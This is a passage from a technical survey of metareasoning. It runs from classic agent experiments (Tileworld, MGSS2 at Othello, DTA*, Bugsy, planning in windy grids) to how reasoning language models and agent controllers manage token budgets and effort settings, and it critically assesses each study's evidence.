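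The comparison also favored the adaptive agent because it competed only against the two extremes of commitment. No agent reconsidered every few steps, as Kinny and Georgeff's intermediate one did. A designer who knows how fast the world changes could pick a good interval in advance. The adaptive agent had this knowledge too, because Schut and Wooldridge supplied the distributions, which stayed the same throughout a run. The experiment therefore supports flexible commitment over extreme commitment, but it doesn't test the strongest reason for choosing at run time, which is that conditions may change in ways the designer did not foresee. Schut and Wooldridge intended later agents to learn the distributions themselves.

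### From the grid to a robot

Experimenters can change one thing at a time in a small world, though even Tileworld limits this. *Specification of a test environment and performance measures for perturbation-tolerant cognitive agents* describes Tileworld as perhaps the most popular and adjustable of the standard test worlds, but criticises such worlds because experimenters can isolate and measure only a few of their features. The richer Phoenix simulation, in which agents fight forest fires, has no general method for measuring how complex or changeable its world is, so a researcher who finds that one agent does better there may have trouble working out which conditions favoured it.

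Small worlds also leave out problems that a real robot would have. Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, in *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, illustrate this with Milou, a robot that collects potato crisps from rooms A and B of a food factory and takes them to a laboratory. Tileworld experiments concentrate on how often to deliberate in a changing world. Milou must also detect when a plan is failing, or it may circle for ever outside a closed door. Its sensors are unreliable, so it can never confirm that the door is closed.

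Parsons and colleagues combined an intention-based deliberator, which runs every two seconds, with a navigation system that runs ten times a second. The navigation system continually rates how adequate its current plan is on a scale from 0 to 1. A drop in this rating is one of the events that prompt the deliberator to reconsider.

In a simulated run, Milou set off for room A. After about 20 seconds, it found the main door closed, and the rating dropped to 0. The navigation system then found another route through a narrow, cluttered corridor and rated it 0.2. At about 30 seconds, the deliberator decided to visit room B first and return to A later. Since room A was still reachable, a monitor that labelled intentions only as achievable or unachievable, like the one Josyula and colleagues proposed, would have let Milou continue into the corridor.

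The run shows that graded information from a robot's lower-level systems can trigger sensible reconsideration. But it was a single run with simulated sensor noise and no other policy for comparison, so it doesn't show how often the trigger would fire needlessly or whether a simple timer would have worked as well.

### Fewer positions at Othello

Russell and Wefald tested their program, MGSS\*, at Othello against *alpha-beta search*, the standard method for two-player games. Alpha-beta search looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines of play that can't affect the result. MGSS\* chose which positions to examine by their estimated net value. Because both programs scored positions with the same evaluation function, Russell and Wefald could attribute MGSS\*'s clear victory to its choice of positions and not to more accurate scoring.

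MGSS\* treated the examination of all the moves available from a position as a single computation. Russell's later version, MGSS2, decides about each of those moves separately. Suppose it is considering a move and has looked at some of the opponent's replies. It estimates whether any of the *n* remaining replies is likely to be worse for it than those it has seen. If each has an independent probability *q* of being worse, the chance that at least one of them is worse is

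$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If *q* is 10%, this chance is 34% when four replies remain and 10% when one remains. The program can therefore stop before examining every reply, but it still needs to assess whether a worse reply would change its choice of move.

Russell tested MGSS2 against alpha-beta at two search depths, using random starting positions and alternating which program played black:

| **Depth of alpha-beta search** | **Wins: MGSS2** | **Wins: alpha-beta** | **Positions examined: MGSS2** | **Positions examined: alpha-beta** |
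|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

The wins alone are weak evidence that MGSS2 was the better player. Russell adjusted the penalty for time at each depth so that MGSS2 would play at least as well as its opponent, and eight games are too few to separate two strong players. If the programs were equally good, MGSS2 would still win six or more games out of eight about 14% of the time. The more important result is that MGSS2 played competitively while examining far fewer positions.

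MGSS2 may not be faster even though it examines fewer positions, because it also has to estimate the value of each computation. Russell says the full formula is "not that easy to evaluate on the fly", and the program uses tables prepared beforehand and approximates some of the calculation. Russell reports no running times. At depth 6 in the table of results, alpha-beta examined about 61 times as many positions, so MGSS2 would be faster unless it spent more than about 61 times as long on each. At depth 2, the limit is about 5 times as long.

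### Looking for a route

Russell and Wefald also applied their method to problems without an opponent. They started from Richard Korf's RTA\* algorithm, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead, makes the move that seems to lead to the shortest route, and searches again from the new position. Their alternative, DTA\*, instead decides during the search which positions to expand and when to stop.

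Prasangsit (1999) summarises the reasoning behind DTA\*. The program's estimates of the remaining distance start as lower bounds, so further search can raise them but not lower them. Searching further from the second-best move will therefore never make it look better. The program can switch to another move only if the best move turns out to be worse than it seemed.

Suppose the best move has an estimated route length of 20 and the second-best has one of 22. The search below the best move has reached two positions, with estimates of 20 and 21. Both estimates would have to rise above 22 to change the decision, because if either stayed below 22, the best move would still offer a shorter route. DTA\* expands the position with the estimate of 20 first, because it is less likely to rise far enough. If its estimate stays below 22, the program has avoided a needless examination of the other position.

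Russell and Wefald compared DTA\* with SRTA\*, a more efficient version of RTA\* that still searches to a fixed depth. They tested both on the 15-puzzle (a larger version of the Eight Puzzle), robot route planning, and a computer vision problem. The results were encouraging, but whether such a program is useful depends on how long it searches as well as on the route it finds.

### Counting the time

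A later study put search time and route length on the same scale. Burns, Ruml and Do (2013), in *Heuristic Search When Time Matters*, define the utility of a solution *s* found at time *t* as

$$U(s,t) = -(w_f\,g(s) + w_t\,t)$$

where *g*(*s*) is the cost of carrying out the solution, and the weights $w_f$ and $w_t$ express how much the user cares about that cost and about search time. If both are in seconds and the weights are equal, the program tries to minimise the total time between receiving a goal and reaching it.

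Burns and colleagues demonstrate the difference with three video-game characters, each using a different algorithm to find a path. The first uses A\*, a standard algorithm that finds the shortest path. The second uses Bugsy, the researchers' own algorithm, and reaches the goal while the A\* character is still standing in place, planning. The third tries only to find a path quickly. It sets off almost at once but takes such a roundabout route that it arrives about 30 seconds after the A\* character.

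Bugsy takes the user's weights into account as it decides where to search. Burns and colleagues compared it with DTA\*, with anytime search under Hansen and Zilberstein's stopping policy, and with several algorithms that ignore the user's preferences. They also tested a very simple method based on weighted A\*, which ranks each position by

$$f(n) = g(n) + w\,h(n)$$

where *g*(*n*) is the cost of reaching the position and *h*(*n*) is the estimated cost of getting from there to the goal. A higher *w* makes the algorithm head more directly for the goal. It usually finds a path sooner, and the path costs at most *w* times as much as the best one. The simple method picks the value of *w* that gave the best results on training problems and keeps it fixed.

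When the training problems were representative, this fixed setting worked best. It clearly beat anytime search with a stopping policy, even though that policy also used training data and could respond to each search's progress. Without representative problems, Burns and colleagues recommend Bugsy, which needs no training and sometimes did as well as the trained methods. They do not recommend DTA\* in either case.

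The stopping policy may have performed poorly because it can choose when to stop an anytime algorithm but not what the algorithm does before then. The algorithm produces the same series of solutions for a user in a hurry as for a patient one, and may waste time on solutions that nobody will use. Changing *w* alters how the algorithm searches. The result therefore favours control over the search process, whether by a designer beforehand or by the program at run time.

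A fixed stopping rule can guarantee a limit on total time without any training. Burns and colleagues describe a method by Shekhar and Dutta that can stop an anytime search when the time spent searching equals the time needed to carry out the best solution so far. Search and execution time combined are then at most twice the lowest possible total. In a small test, Hansen and Zilberstein's policy did better than this kind of rule, but it needed training on earlier runs.

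### Planning while the wind blows

DTA\* and Bugsy assume that the agent knows the result of every move. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), Christopher Lin, Andrey Kolobov, Ece Kamar and Eric Horvitz consider agents whose moves have uncertain results and whose surroundings may move them while they think. A drone, for example, drifts while it thinks unless it uses energy to stay in place.

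As in Budd and colleagues' formalisation, each state of the control problem includes the planner's complete internal state. At each step, the agent can either think, which advances the planner, or take the action the planner currently recommends. The agent aims to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost, including the cost of thinking.

Lin and colleagues prove that the time needed to find the best way to control a planner is at most polynomial in the time the planner takes to finish. They do this by running the planner to the end, recording every state it passes through, and solving the larger decision problem made from these records. This looks more hopeful than Conitzer and Sandholm's hardness results, but the task is simpler, since the agent only decides whether to continue with one planner rather than choosing among many computations.

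The method in the proof is useless in practice. On a grid of 10,000 squares, a planner that passes through 1,000 internal states creates a control problem with 10 million states. By the time the agent has recorded all the planner's states, it has already finished the planning it was supposed to be deciding about. The proof also assumes that the agent knows how the planner will move between internal states.

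Lin and colleagues therefore approximate the value of computation, which here is the difference between two expected costs:

$$VOC = Q^*(\text{act}) - Q^*(\text{think})$$

Each term is the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent takes that option now and continues optimally. The agent thinks when the value is positive. To make the estimate manageable, Lin and colleagues assume the agent will think for at most one more cycle. They use a planner called BRTDP, which keeps an upper bound on the cost of each action and lowers these bounds as it plans. The agent predicts that the next drop in a bound will be no larger than the last one.

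Suppose action A has an upper bound of 50 and action B has an upper bound of 52, and that the last cycle of planning lowered A's bound by 2 and B's by 10. The method assumes that the next cycle will lower both by the same random fraction of those amounts, with every fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely.

| **Fraction of the last drop** | **Bound for A** | **Bound for B** | **Choice after thinking** |
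|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 52 | A |
| 0.25 | 49.5 | 49.5 | Either |
| 0.5 | 49 | 47 | B |
| 1 | 48 | 42 | B |

The agent currently favours A but expects to switch to B three times out of four. Averaged over all the fractions, the better bound after thinking is 46.75 and the bound for A is 49, so the expected benefit of thinking is 2.25. If the agent stays where it is while it thinks, it should think for another cycle when that cycle costs less than 2.25. If A would remain the better action at every fraction, the benefit would be zero.

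A second version of the method lets the bounds fall independently. It tends to overestimate the value of thinking because it allows for one bound falling sharply while the other hardly moves, even if both have been falling together.

### The metareasoning gap

Better control of reasoning helps an agent little if its initial policy is already good. Lin and colleagues measure the room for improvement with the *metareasoning gap*, the expected cost of following the initial policy divided by the expected cost under the best possible control of reasoning. The denominator is too hard to calculate, so they replace it with the expected cost of the best policy when planning has no cost, which gives an upper bound on the gap.

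The experiments tested the method in simulated worlds built on a 100-by-100 grid with wind. In the simplest, the agent can move 11 squares at a time and the wind pushes it 10, so it advances 21 squares with the wind and 1 against it. The direct route to the goal runs against the prevailing wind, but the wind in most of the neighbouring area is favourable. The agent's initial estimates don't account for the wind, so it takes the direct route. When each move costs 11, this policy has an expected cost equal to 99 moves, while the best policy needs about 9.

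| **World** | **Cost of initial policy** | **Cost of best policy** | **Upper limit on gap** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, varying the cost of thinking | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Wind, varying the cost of moving | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Expensive starting square | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Drifting while thinking | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| Drifting, with an extra helpful wind | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

Lin and colleagues compared their main method with other agents, including one that planned for a fixed number of cycles at the start and then acted, and one that planned at each step with a fixed probability. They tried several settings for each of these two and ran every agent 1,000 times. In the first two worlds, their method beat the best of these settings, whatever the penalties for thinking and moving. It also beat an agent that thought only where it lacked information about how the bounds would change,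 so estimating the value of thinking contributed to its success.

In the third test world, thinking and moving each carry a penalty of 100 in the starting square. Elsewhere, the penalty is 10 for thinking and 11 for moving. An agent that does all its planning at the start therefore does very badly. Lin and colleagues' agent thinks once at the start, because it has no information yet, then leaves and plans where the penalty for thinking is lower. Budd and colleagues' robot in the radioactive area would need to do the same.

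The method gained little in the fourth world, where the wind carries the agent while it thinks, usually away from the goal. A fixed rule of planning for one to three cycles and then acting was close to the best possible. Lin and colleagues' agent did well in many runs, but in others the wind carried it to a square it had never considered. It had no record of how the bounds changed there, so it had to think again while the wind carried it further away. This is a small example of the regress, because the agent had to use resources just to find out whether thinking was worthwhile.

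In the fifth world, an extra wind along the northern edge gave the agent a way back to the goal, and the method did much better, even though the gap at the starting square was smaller than in the fourth world. Lin and colleagues point out that the new wind increased the gap at many other squares, so the gap at the starting square is an imperfect guide to how much an agent can gain from controlling its thinking.

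The gaps in the first worlds are large partly because the experimenters arranged the winds so that the obvious route was a bad one, and gave the agent initial estimates that ignored the wind. These worlds show that the method can recognise a large opportunity for improvement, but not how often such opportunities occur elsewhere. The simulations also count the time spent planning but not the time spent deciding whether to plan. Lin and colleagues keep that decision short, with a running time that grows only in proportion to the number of actions, but on a small problem it may still take as long as a cycle of planning.

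Lin and colleagues also tried predicting several cycles ahead, which should have helped the agent recognise when thinking would become useful only after a few cycles. This performed poorly because errors accumulated with each prediction. Looking ahead worked better for Svegliato and colleagues' agent, which used the whole record of its run rather than just the latest change in each bound.

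## How well do reasoning models control their own thinking?

Lin and colleagues' agent had a planner and a separate rule that compared thinking with acting. A *reasoning model*, a language model trained to write out its working before it answers, usually has no such rule. A single network produces the working, ends it and gives the answer. Its control over its own thinking comes from training, and companies add settings that let users adjust that thinking.

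### How training controls reasoning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network gives every possible next token a probability, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a reasoning model has just found that *x* = 4. It might check the result, try another method or write the marker that ends its reasoning. If the marker has a probability of 60%, the model stops there about 60% of the time. Many choices like this determine how long the model reasons and which steps it takes.

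Training sets these probabilities through the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Hu, Roshan and Varma explain in *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) that DeepSeek's R1 was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. If checking an equation often catches a mistake, this training makes a check more likely after similar equations. The running model doesn't calculate what the check is worth, so its control is implicit. It may write that an approach is taking too long and then switch to another, which looks more like explicit control. But the design doesn't require such remarks, and training also influences when the model writes them.

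A reward based only on correct answers does not penalize long reasoning. If another 1,000 tokens raise the chance of a correct answer from 98.0% to 98.1%, writing them increases the expected reward. This encourages *overthinking*, or reasoning that adds little or nothing to the answer. *CARE* (2026) describes video-reasoning models that write too much on simple problems and too little on hard ones. Shortening all reasoning equally would reduce overthinking but make the shortfall on hard problems worse.

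Many developers therefore add a *length penalty* to the reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001, another 1,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. The penalty serves the same purpose as Russell and Wefald's time cost, but the designer sets it once for all later users and questions. *CARE* treats a fixed penalty as too rigid and changes the preferred length during training as the model improves.

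Reasoning models can also commit too early to a poor approach. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* cites work by Luo and colleagues, which found that models that do this seldom recover and that their performance falls by nearly 20%. A length penalty doesn't address this directly, since a model can follow a poor approach and still be brief. *MGV* proposes that a model assess a problem's difficulty and choose a strategy before it starts, but reports no experiments.

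### Putting the value of reasoning into the reward

De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, took their training reward from the value of computation. For a question *x* with correct answer *y*, a chain of reasoning *z* earns

$$R(x,y,z) = \log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid z, x)$ is the probability that the model gives the correct answer after writing the reasoning, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability without it. The function $l(z)$ gives the length of the reasoning in tokens, and $\gamma$ is the penalty per token. The first two terms measure the benefit of reasoning, and the last subtracts the penalty for its length.

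An invented example with $\gamma$ = 0.002 shows the effect:

| **Question** | **Reasoning** | **Chance of correct answer** | **Benefit** | **Cost** | **Reward** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | None | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 50 tokens | 70% | 1.03 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Hard | 200 tokens | 90% | 1.28 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Easy | None | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 50 tokens | 99% | 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.06 |

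The reward is highest for brief reasoning on the hard question and for no reasoning on the easy one. With a lower $\gamma$, the longer chain would earn the highest reward on the hard question.

The formula requires the correct answer, which the trainer has but the finished model doesn't. It also measures what a particular chain achieved, whereas Russell and Wefald's agent estimates beforehand what a computation is likely to achieve. Training on these measurements from many chains gives the model a general tendency to write more where reasoning has usually helped. The value of computation is therefore calculated explicitly during training but is only implicit when the model is used. Hansen and Zilberstein's stopping table is similar, except that its designer can read it.

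For a given question, the second term is the same for every chain, so it doesn't affect which chain scores highest. The method is closer to an ordinary length penalty than it looks from the formula. But it gives the answer a graded score instead of marking it right or wrong, so it doesn't need a program that can check answers.

The training procedure, *expert iteration*, has the model write several chains for each question, trains it on those with the best scores, and repeats. The main comparison was with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on its own successful reasoning without penalising length. A later version of *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* reports the average length of reasoning on hard and easy questions for two of Meta's Llama models:

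| **Model** | **Method** | **Tokens: hard** | **Tokens: easy** | **Reduction on easy questions** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Examples in the prompt | 210 | 170 | 19% |
| Llama 3B | STaR | 195 | 128 | 34% |
| Llama 3B | Value of computation | 145 | 72 | 50% |
| Llama 8B | Examples in the prompt | 198 | 151 | 24% |
| Llama 8B | STaR | 202 | 130 | 36% |
| Llama 8B | Value of computation | 139 | 89 | 36% |

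Both models wrote less, but only the smaller one became better at telling easy questions from hard ones. The larger one shortened its reasoning by about the same proportion on easy and hard questions. Training still mattered, because versions of these models trained to follow instructions but not to economise wrote almost the same amount on easy and hard questions when simply told to reason.

On general-knowledge questions unlike those used in training, the models wrote 28% to 36% fewer tokens than with STaR. The savings were larger in subjects that depend on recalling facts than in physics or engineering, as one would hope. Accuracy rose from 27.0 to 29.5 for the smaller model and fell from 40.2 to 36.4 for the larger. The fall is somewhat more than sampling error would usually produce, so writing less may have reduced the larger model's accuracy.

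The first version of the paper reported 47% fewer tokens than prompting with examples, and the later version reported 20% to 37% fewer across three models. These models typically wrote a few hundred tokens at most, while current reasoning models can write tens of thousands. Agents also use tools, and De Sabbata and colleagues' reward does not penalize tool use.

Arora and Zanette found that a length penalty could shorten the mathematical reasoning of models that already reasoned at length. In *DeepJEPA* (2026), a model that predicts its surroundings also learns to estimate when another internal update is worthwhile. It learns this from labels, available only during training, that show how much each update reduced the error. According to *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026), Hammar and colleagues treat a model's repeated revision of an answer as a stopping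 problem and derive a threshold that stays the same however many rounds remain.

### Effort settings and budgets

A penalty fixed in training can't suit both a customer who wants a quick summary and one who is checking a proof. Companies therefore let users adjust how much a model thinks. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Most models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium. The guide describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget".

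Within a level, the model determines for each request whether to think and how much. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model may answer a simple factual question directly and reason at length about a difficult bug. Instructions in the prompt can also change how readily it thinks, though the effect may depend on the exact wording. The model tends to think less per request as a conversation grows longer.

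OpenAI's models work similarly. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written for GPT-5.5, says that models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones at every effort level. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, users can't switch reasoning off completely in GPT-6 Astra, but an application can raise or lower the effort during a conversation. Google Cloud lets users cap the number of thinking tokens in Gemini 2.5 and earlier models, and set a thinking level in Gemini 3 and later ones. Gemini 3 Pro adjusts its own thinking by default.

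These settings leave customers to solve much of the designer's problem. Anthropic says that most of Fable 5.2's gain in capability is present at high effort and that gains above that level are uneven. It advises customers to test several levels on their own tasks and not to reuse their settings from an earlier model. In effect, customers have to measure a performance profile, as the designers of anytime algorithms did, and measure it again when the model changes.

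Training for efficiency doesn't eliminate all unnecessary work either. OpenAI trained Astra to complete tasks with fewer tokens and retries, but warns in its guide that the model may test a small code change more broadly than necessary. OpenAI suggests a prompt instructing the model to repeat tests only after new changes, failures or unresolved concerns. This instruction is a handwritten control rule much like Davis's, but it is in English and the model may not follow it exactly.

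An agent may spread a task over many requests, so a setting for each request doesn't limit the whole task. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature, still in beta in late 2026, that shows the model a running count of the tokens it has left for a task. In its example, the model has 100,000 tokens to audit a program for security problems. It uses 5,000 to think and call a tool, the tool's output takes 2,800, and the next round of thinking and tool use takes 4,000, leaving 88,200. After another tool result and a report, 81,000 remain.

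| **Anthropic's control** | **What it covers** | **Is it binding?** |
|---|---|---|
| Effort level | How readily and deeply the model thinks | No, and it names no number of tokens |
| Task budget | The whole task, including tool results | No, the model may overrun it |
| Output limit | Thinking and answer in a single request | Yes, output stops when it reaches the limit |

The binding limit is the crudest because it can cut the model off before it writes an answer. The task budget gives the model time to finish properly, but it shows how much of the budget is left and not which parts of the program most need auditing.

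### Adapting to one problem

Hu and colleagues asked whether models reason efficiently even when their training reward doesn't penalise token use. In their task, two of several variables determine an output by a known logical rule, and the model has to identify the pair from a record of trials. It can test one pair at a time against the whole record, or go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that don't fit.

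The better method depends on the rule. Suppose there are 16 variables, which form 120 possible pairs, and the output is on in a trial where eight variables are on. Under AND, both variables in the pair must be on, which leaves 28 pairs. Under XOR, exactly one must be on, which leaves 64. Elimination therefore narrows the search much faster under AND, while under XOR the model has to keep track of a long list.

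Hu and colleagues gave 3,000 such problems to DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and to two versions of Qwen3, one trained to reason and the other to follow instructions. The models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables, and increasingly switched to elimination as the number grew. They switched less under XOR and its opposite, XNOR, where the Qwen models hardly used elimination. They also wrote more as the number of variables or trials grew, and wrote the most under XOR and XNOR. R1 remained almost perfectly accurate throughout, while V3 became less accurate under those two rules as the problems grew.

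Hu and colleagues conclude that models can learn to use their resources rationally without being rewarded for it. The change of method is good evidence that the models respond to the structure of a problem. The extra length is weaker evidence, because a model that tests 120 pairs will write more than one that tests three, whether or not the extra work is worthwhile. The study also didn't measure the best length, so it doesn't show how close the models came to it. Another language model classified the methods, and its labels matched human labels in 86% of a sample.

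This study, De Sabbata and colleagues' results, and the companies' descriptions of adaptive thinking all concern one problem at a time. Using another 1,000 tokens then adds only time and expense, but when several problems share a budget, it also leaves fewer tokens for the others.

### Dividing one budget among several questions

Suppose a model has 6,000 tokens for an exam with three questions. The first is worth 2 points and takes 4,000 tokens to solve. The second is worth 10 points and the third 9, and each takes 3,000 tokens. A model that works in order solves the first question, runs out partway through the second and scores 2, while one that skips the first solves the other two and scores 19. This is a knapsack problem like the one in Conitzer and Sandholm's proof, but harder because the model doesn't know beforehand how many tokens each question needs.

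*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, August 2026) gave seven models exams of this kind. Five were open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters: two small models trained on R1's output and three versions of Qwen3. The others were DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 competition mathematics questions, with 50 exams of each length. The model saw all the questions, their point values and the total budget at the start. It could work in any order, skip questions or return to them. Once it finished reasoning or reached the limit, it gave its answers in a separate step that didn't count towards the budget.

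Fan and colleagues measured effort as the number of tokens a model used on each question. They split the reasoning wherever the model named a question and assigned the text that followed to that question. They then correlated the token counts with each question's position, difficulty and points. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings match, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one reverses the other. When they tested position and difficulty, every question was worth the same number of points, and each correlation controlled for the other factor. When they tested points, each question was worth a random number from 1 to 15.

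| **Correlation, averaged over seven models** | **5 questions** | **10 questions** | **20 questions** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Tokens and points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Order of work and position in the exam | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Order of work and points | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given, reasoned less about later ones and barely adjusted for how many points each was worth. When given 20 questions, the five open-weight models made a substantial attempt at 40% of them on average, V4 Pro at 29% and V4 Flash at 23%.

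A model that chooses well can still show a weak correlation between tokens and points, because some valuable questions are easy and need few tokens. Fan and colleagues therefore measured points per token. They gave each model every question on its own, with up to 40,960 tokens, and recorded how many it used. A question that the model still got wrong counted as worth zero points. In 10-question exams with random points and the easiest questions first, the questions that the models worked on overlapped 59% with those offering the most points per token, the same as if they had chosen at random. The overlap with the earliest questions was 76%. The models used about a third of all tokens on questions that the same model had failed even with the large budget.

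Fan and colleagues interpret the falling correlation between effort and difficulty as a sign that models react to difficulty once they are working on a question and don't plan for it. That fits the other results, but part of the fall may occur because models don't reach every question. In the longest exams, they spent no tokens on more than half the questions, so their effort on those questions couldn't vary with difficulty.

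### Can prompts fix the priorities?

Prompting the models to plan how they divided the budget made them spread their effort more widely, but didn't direct it to the more valuable questions. Fan and colleagues added a prompt pointing out that questions differ in difficulty and asking the model to plan how to use its budget. With 20 questions, the open-weight models' coverage rose from 40% to 54%. But they still followed the order of the exam almost as closely as before, and V4 Pro followed it more closely. The correlation between tokens and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. A hint that the model could skip questions raised coverage by 5 percentage points, and a hint to recheck early answers slightly reduced it.

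When the exam's easy questions were worth the most and came first, working in order was close to the best strategy. When Fan and colleagues put the hard, low-value questions first, the two V4 models still tended to work in order, and their scores fell by 16 to 19 percentage points on average. Most of the open-weight models scored about the same either way, and one of them, the largest Qwen3 model, tended to work against the printed order. The tendency to follow the order is therefore strong but not universal in these models, and it lowered the scores of the stronger V4 models more.

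In a smaller test, four of the models had to predict the output of short Python functions, with a budget about three times what a typical function required. They followed the given order almost perfectly (correlation 0.99), and tokens and points were almost uncorrelated (about 0.02). Planning prompts hardly changed coverage, since the budget was only enough for about three functions however a model divided it.

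Fan and colleagues tested a simple fixed rule that divided the budget equally and gave the model each mathematics question separately. With five questions, the models scored an average of 2.6 percentage points higher when they divided the budget themselves. With 10, the two methods were almost level, and with 20, all seven models did worse when they divided it themselves, by an average of 5 points. The equal split also kept the models from being distracted by other questions, since they saw only one at a time. Even so, a model with good control should beat an equal split most clearly in long exams, where it can gain the most by skipping questions.

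The tests included no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so they don't show how the strongest public models would divide a budget. The prompt also stated the budget only once, and the models had to track how much they had used. A countdown like Anthropic's would remove that difficulty, but it probably wouldn't be enough by itself, because the models made little use of the point values even though they could see them.

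Training may help more. ROI-Reasoning, a method from Fan and colleagues, trains a model to solve or skip each question, with one token limit for all the questions. The model must take the questions in a fixed order, but it can gain a lot just by learning when to skip. In the three-question example, a model that skipped the first question and solved the others in order would get the best possible score.

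## Does a separate controller help language-model agents?

Fan and colleagues' models had to answer the exam questions and manage the token budget at the same time, and they managed the budget badly. A designer can split these jobs between a model that does the work and a controller that directs it. A controller may also help where training alone is not enough. According to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), training a model on worked solutions can strengthen its control over single steps, but does little to teach it to check and correct a whole solution. However, a controller uses model calls or tokens of its own.

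### One cycle of the Meta-Reasoning Agent

Meta's Meta-Reasoning Agent cycles through four stages called assess, propose, evaluate and dispatch. Suppose it is writing an olympiad proof, has used 40 of its 100 model calls, and has just received new attempts from two workers.

In the assess stage, the controller reads both attempts in full and labels each as likely correct, incomplete or fundamentally flawed. It then rewrites its short summary of the run, for example to note that the first attempt works except for one missing case. It sees only the titles of older outputs but can retrieve any of those outputs from memory.

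In the propose stage, the controller lists possible next steps, such as repairing the missing case. Dahal and colleagues hide the remaining budget from the controller at this stage so that it doesn't rule out resource-intensive ideas too early.

The controller receives the budget in the evaluate stage. It describes the expected gain from each step and the resources it would use, rates the step as high, medium or low value, and recommends how many workers should try it. In the dispatch stage, it sends each worker an instruction and a selection of earlier outputs. A worker repairing the missing case would get the problem, the instruction and the first attempt, but not the controller's account of the run. The controller can't write an answer itself, so to stop, it has to submit something already in memory.

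### A judgement in words

In the evaluate stage, the controller judges the same two quantities that appear in Russell and Wefald's formula, the benefit of a computation and its cost. But it compares them in words, without probabilities or utilities, so its ratings are as ambiguous as Davis's "useful". A "high value" step could have a good chance of making a small repair or a small chance of completing the proof. On the reasoning problems, if the budget won't cover every high-value step, the controller is prompted to prefer the one that settles the most open questions. Expected gain per call is the second criterion, whereas Etzioni's agent would have put it first.

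Dahal and colleagues tested how well the controller judges finished work. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on olympiad proofs, they paired correct attempts with incorrect ones. The controller's verdicts ranked the correct attempt higher about 88% of the time, counting ties as half, while the workers' own confidence ratings did so only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The difference was smaller with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. This shows that the controller can often recognise a good answer, but the test didn't measure the separate skill of predicting which step will produce one.

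### The comparison with direct control

Dahal and colleagues compared the Meta-Reasoning Agent with the Direct Control Agent, which picks each action in a single model call, on four benchmarks. Each agent could make up to 100 model calls per problem on three of them and up to 1,200 on the fourth, ProgramBench. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The score is the share of hidden tests that the new program passes.

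| **Benchmark** | **Gemini 3.1 Pro: direct / separate** | **GPT-5.5: direct / separate** | **Opus 4.8: direct / separate** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs (30 problems) | 82.7 / 91.3 | 93.3 / 94.6 | 78.0 / 80.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2, visual puzzles (120) | 77.5 / 84.2 | 75.8 / 79.2 | 77.5 / 80.0 |
| LongCoT-mini, long reasoning problems (507) | 53.5 / 62.7 | 64.7 / 65.1 | 65.3 / 66.5 |
| ProgramBench (200) | 46.9 / 48.7 | 63.7 / 71.5 | 65.3 / 67.2 |

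The agent with the separate controller scored higher in all 12 pairings, by about 4 points on average. This would be very unlikely if the designs were equally good, although the pairings aren't independent because they share models and problems. Some of the individual margins are too small to mean much. On LongCoT-mini, the lead with GPT-5.5 was about two problems out of 507, and on ARC-AGI-2, the lead with Opus 4.8 was three out of 120. On ProgramBench, the agent also beat two commercial coding agents running on the same models, Codex (58.0% with GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (65.5% with Opus 4.8).

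### Why a small budget reverses the result

With Opus 4.8 and a limit of only 400 calls on ProgramBench, the agent with a separate controller scored 56.6%, compared with 62.7% for the agent without one. Each cycle with the separate controller uses at least four calls from the limit before any worker starts. If every cycle launches two single-call workers, a limit of 24 calls allows at most four cycles and 8 worker calls. An agent that makes each decision in one call can run eight cycles and 16 worker calls within the same limit.

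The controller takes the same share of a large budget as of a small one, but losing those worker calls matters less when the budget is large. Direct control with Opus 4.8 gained only 2.6 points when it went from 376 calls to 768, so the extra calls helped little. With a small budget, each call taken from the workers might still have improved the program a lot. As in the earlier break-even example, the overhead is worthwhile only if better choices make up for the work it displaces.

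The four-call minimum probably doesn't explain the whole deficit on ProgramBench, where each worker is a coding agent that makes many calls. If a worker used 40 calls, the minimum overhead would be only 4 calls in 44. But the overhead can exceed this minimum because a stage can take extra calls to read earlier reports or inspect code. The prompts also encourage the controller to have finished features independently tested, which helps only if enough calls remain to fix any problems the tests reveal.

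### What the comparison doesn't separate

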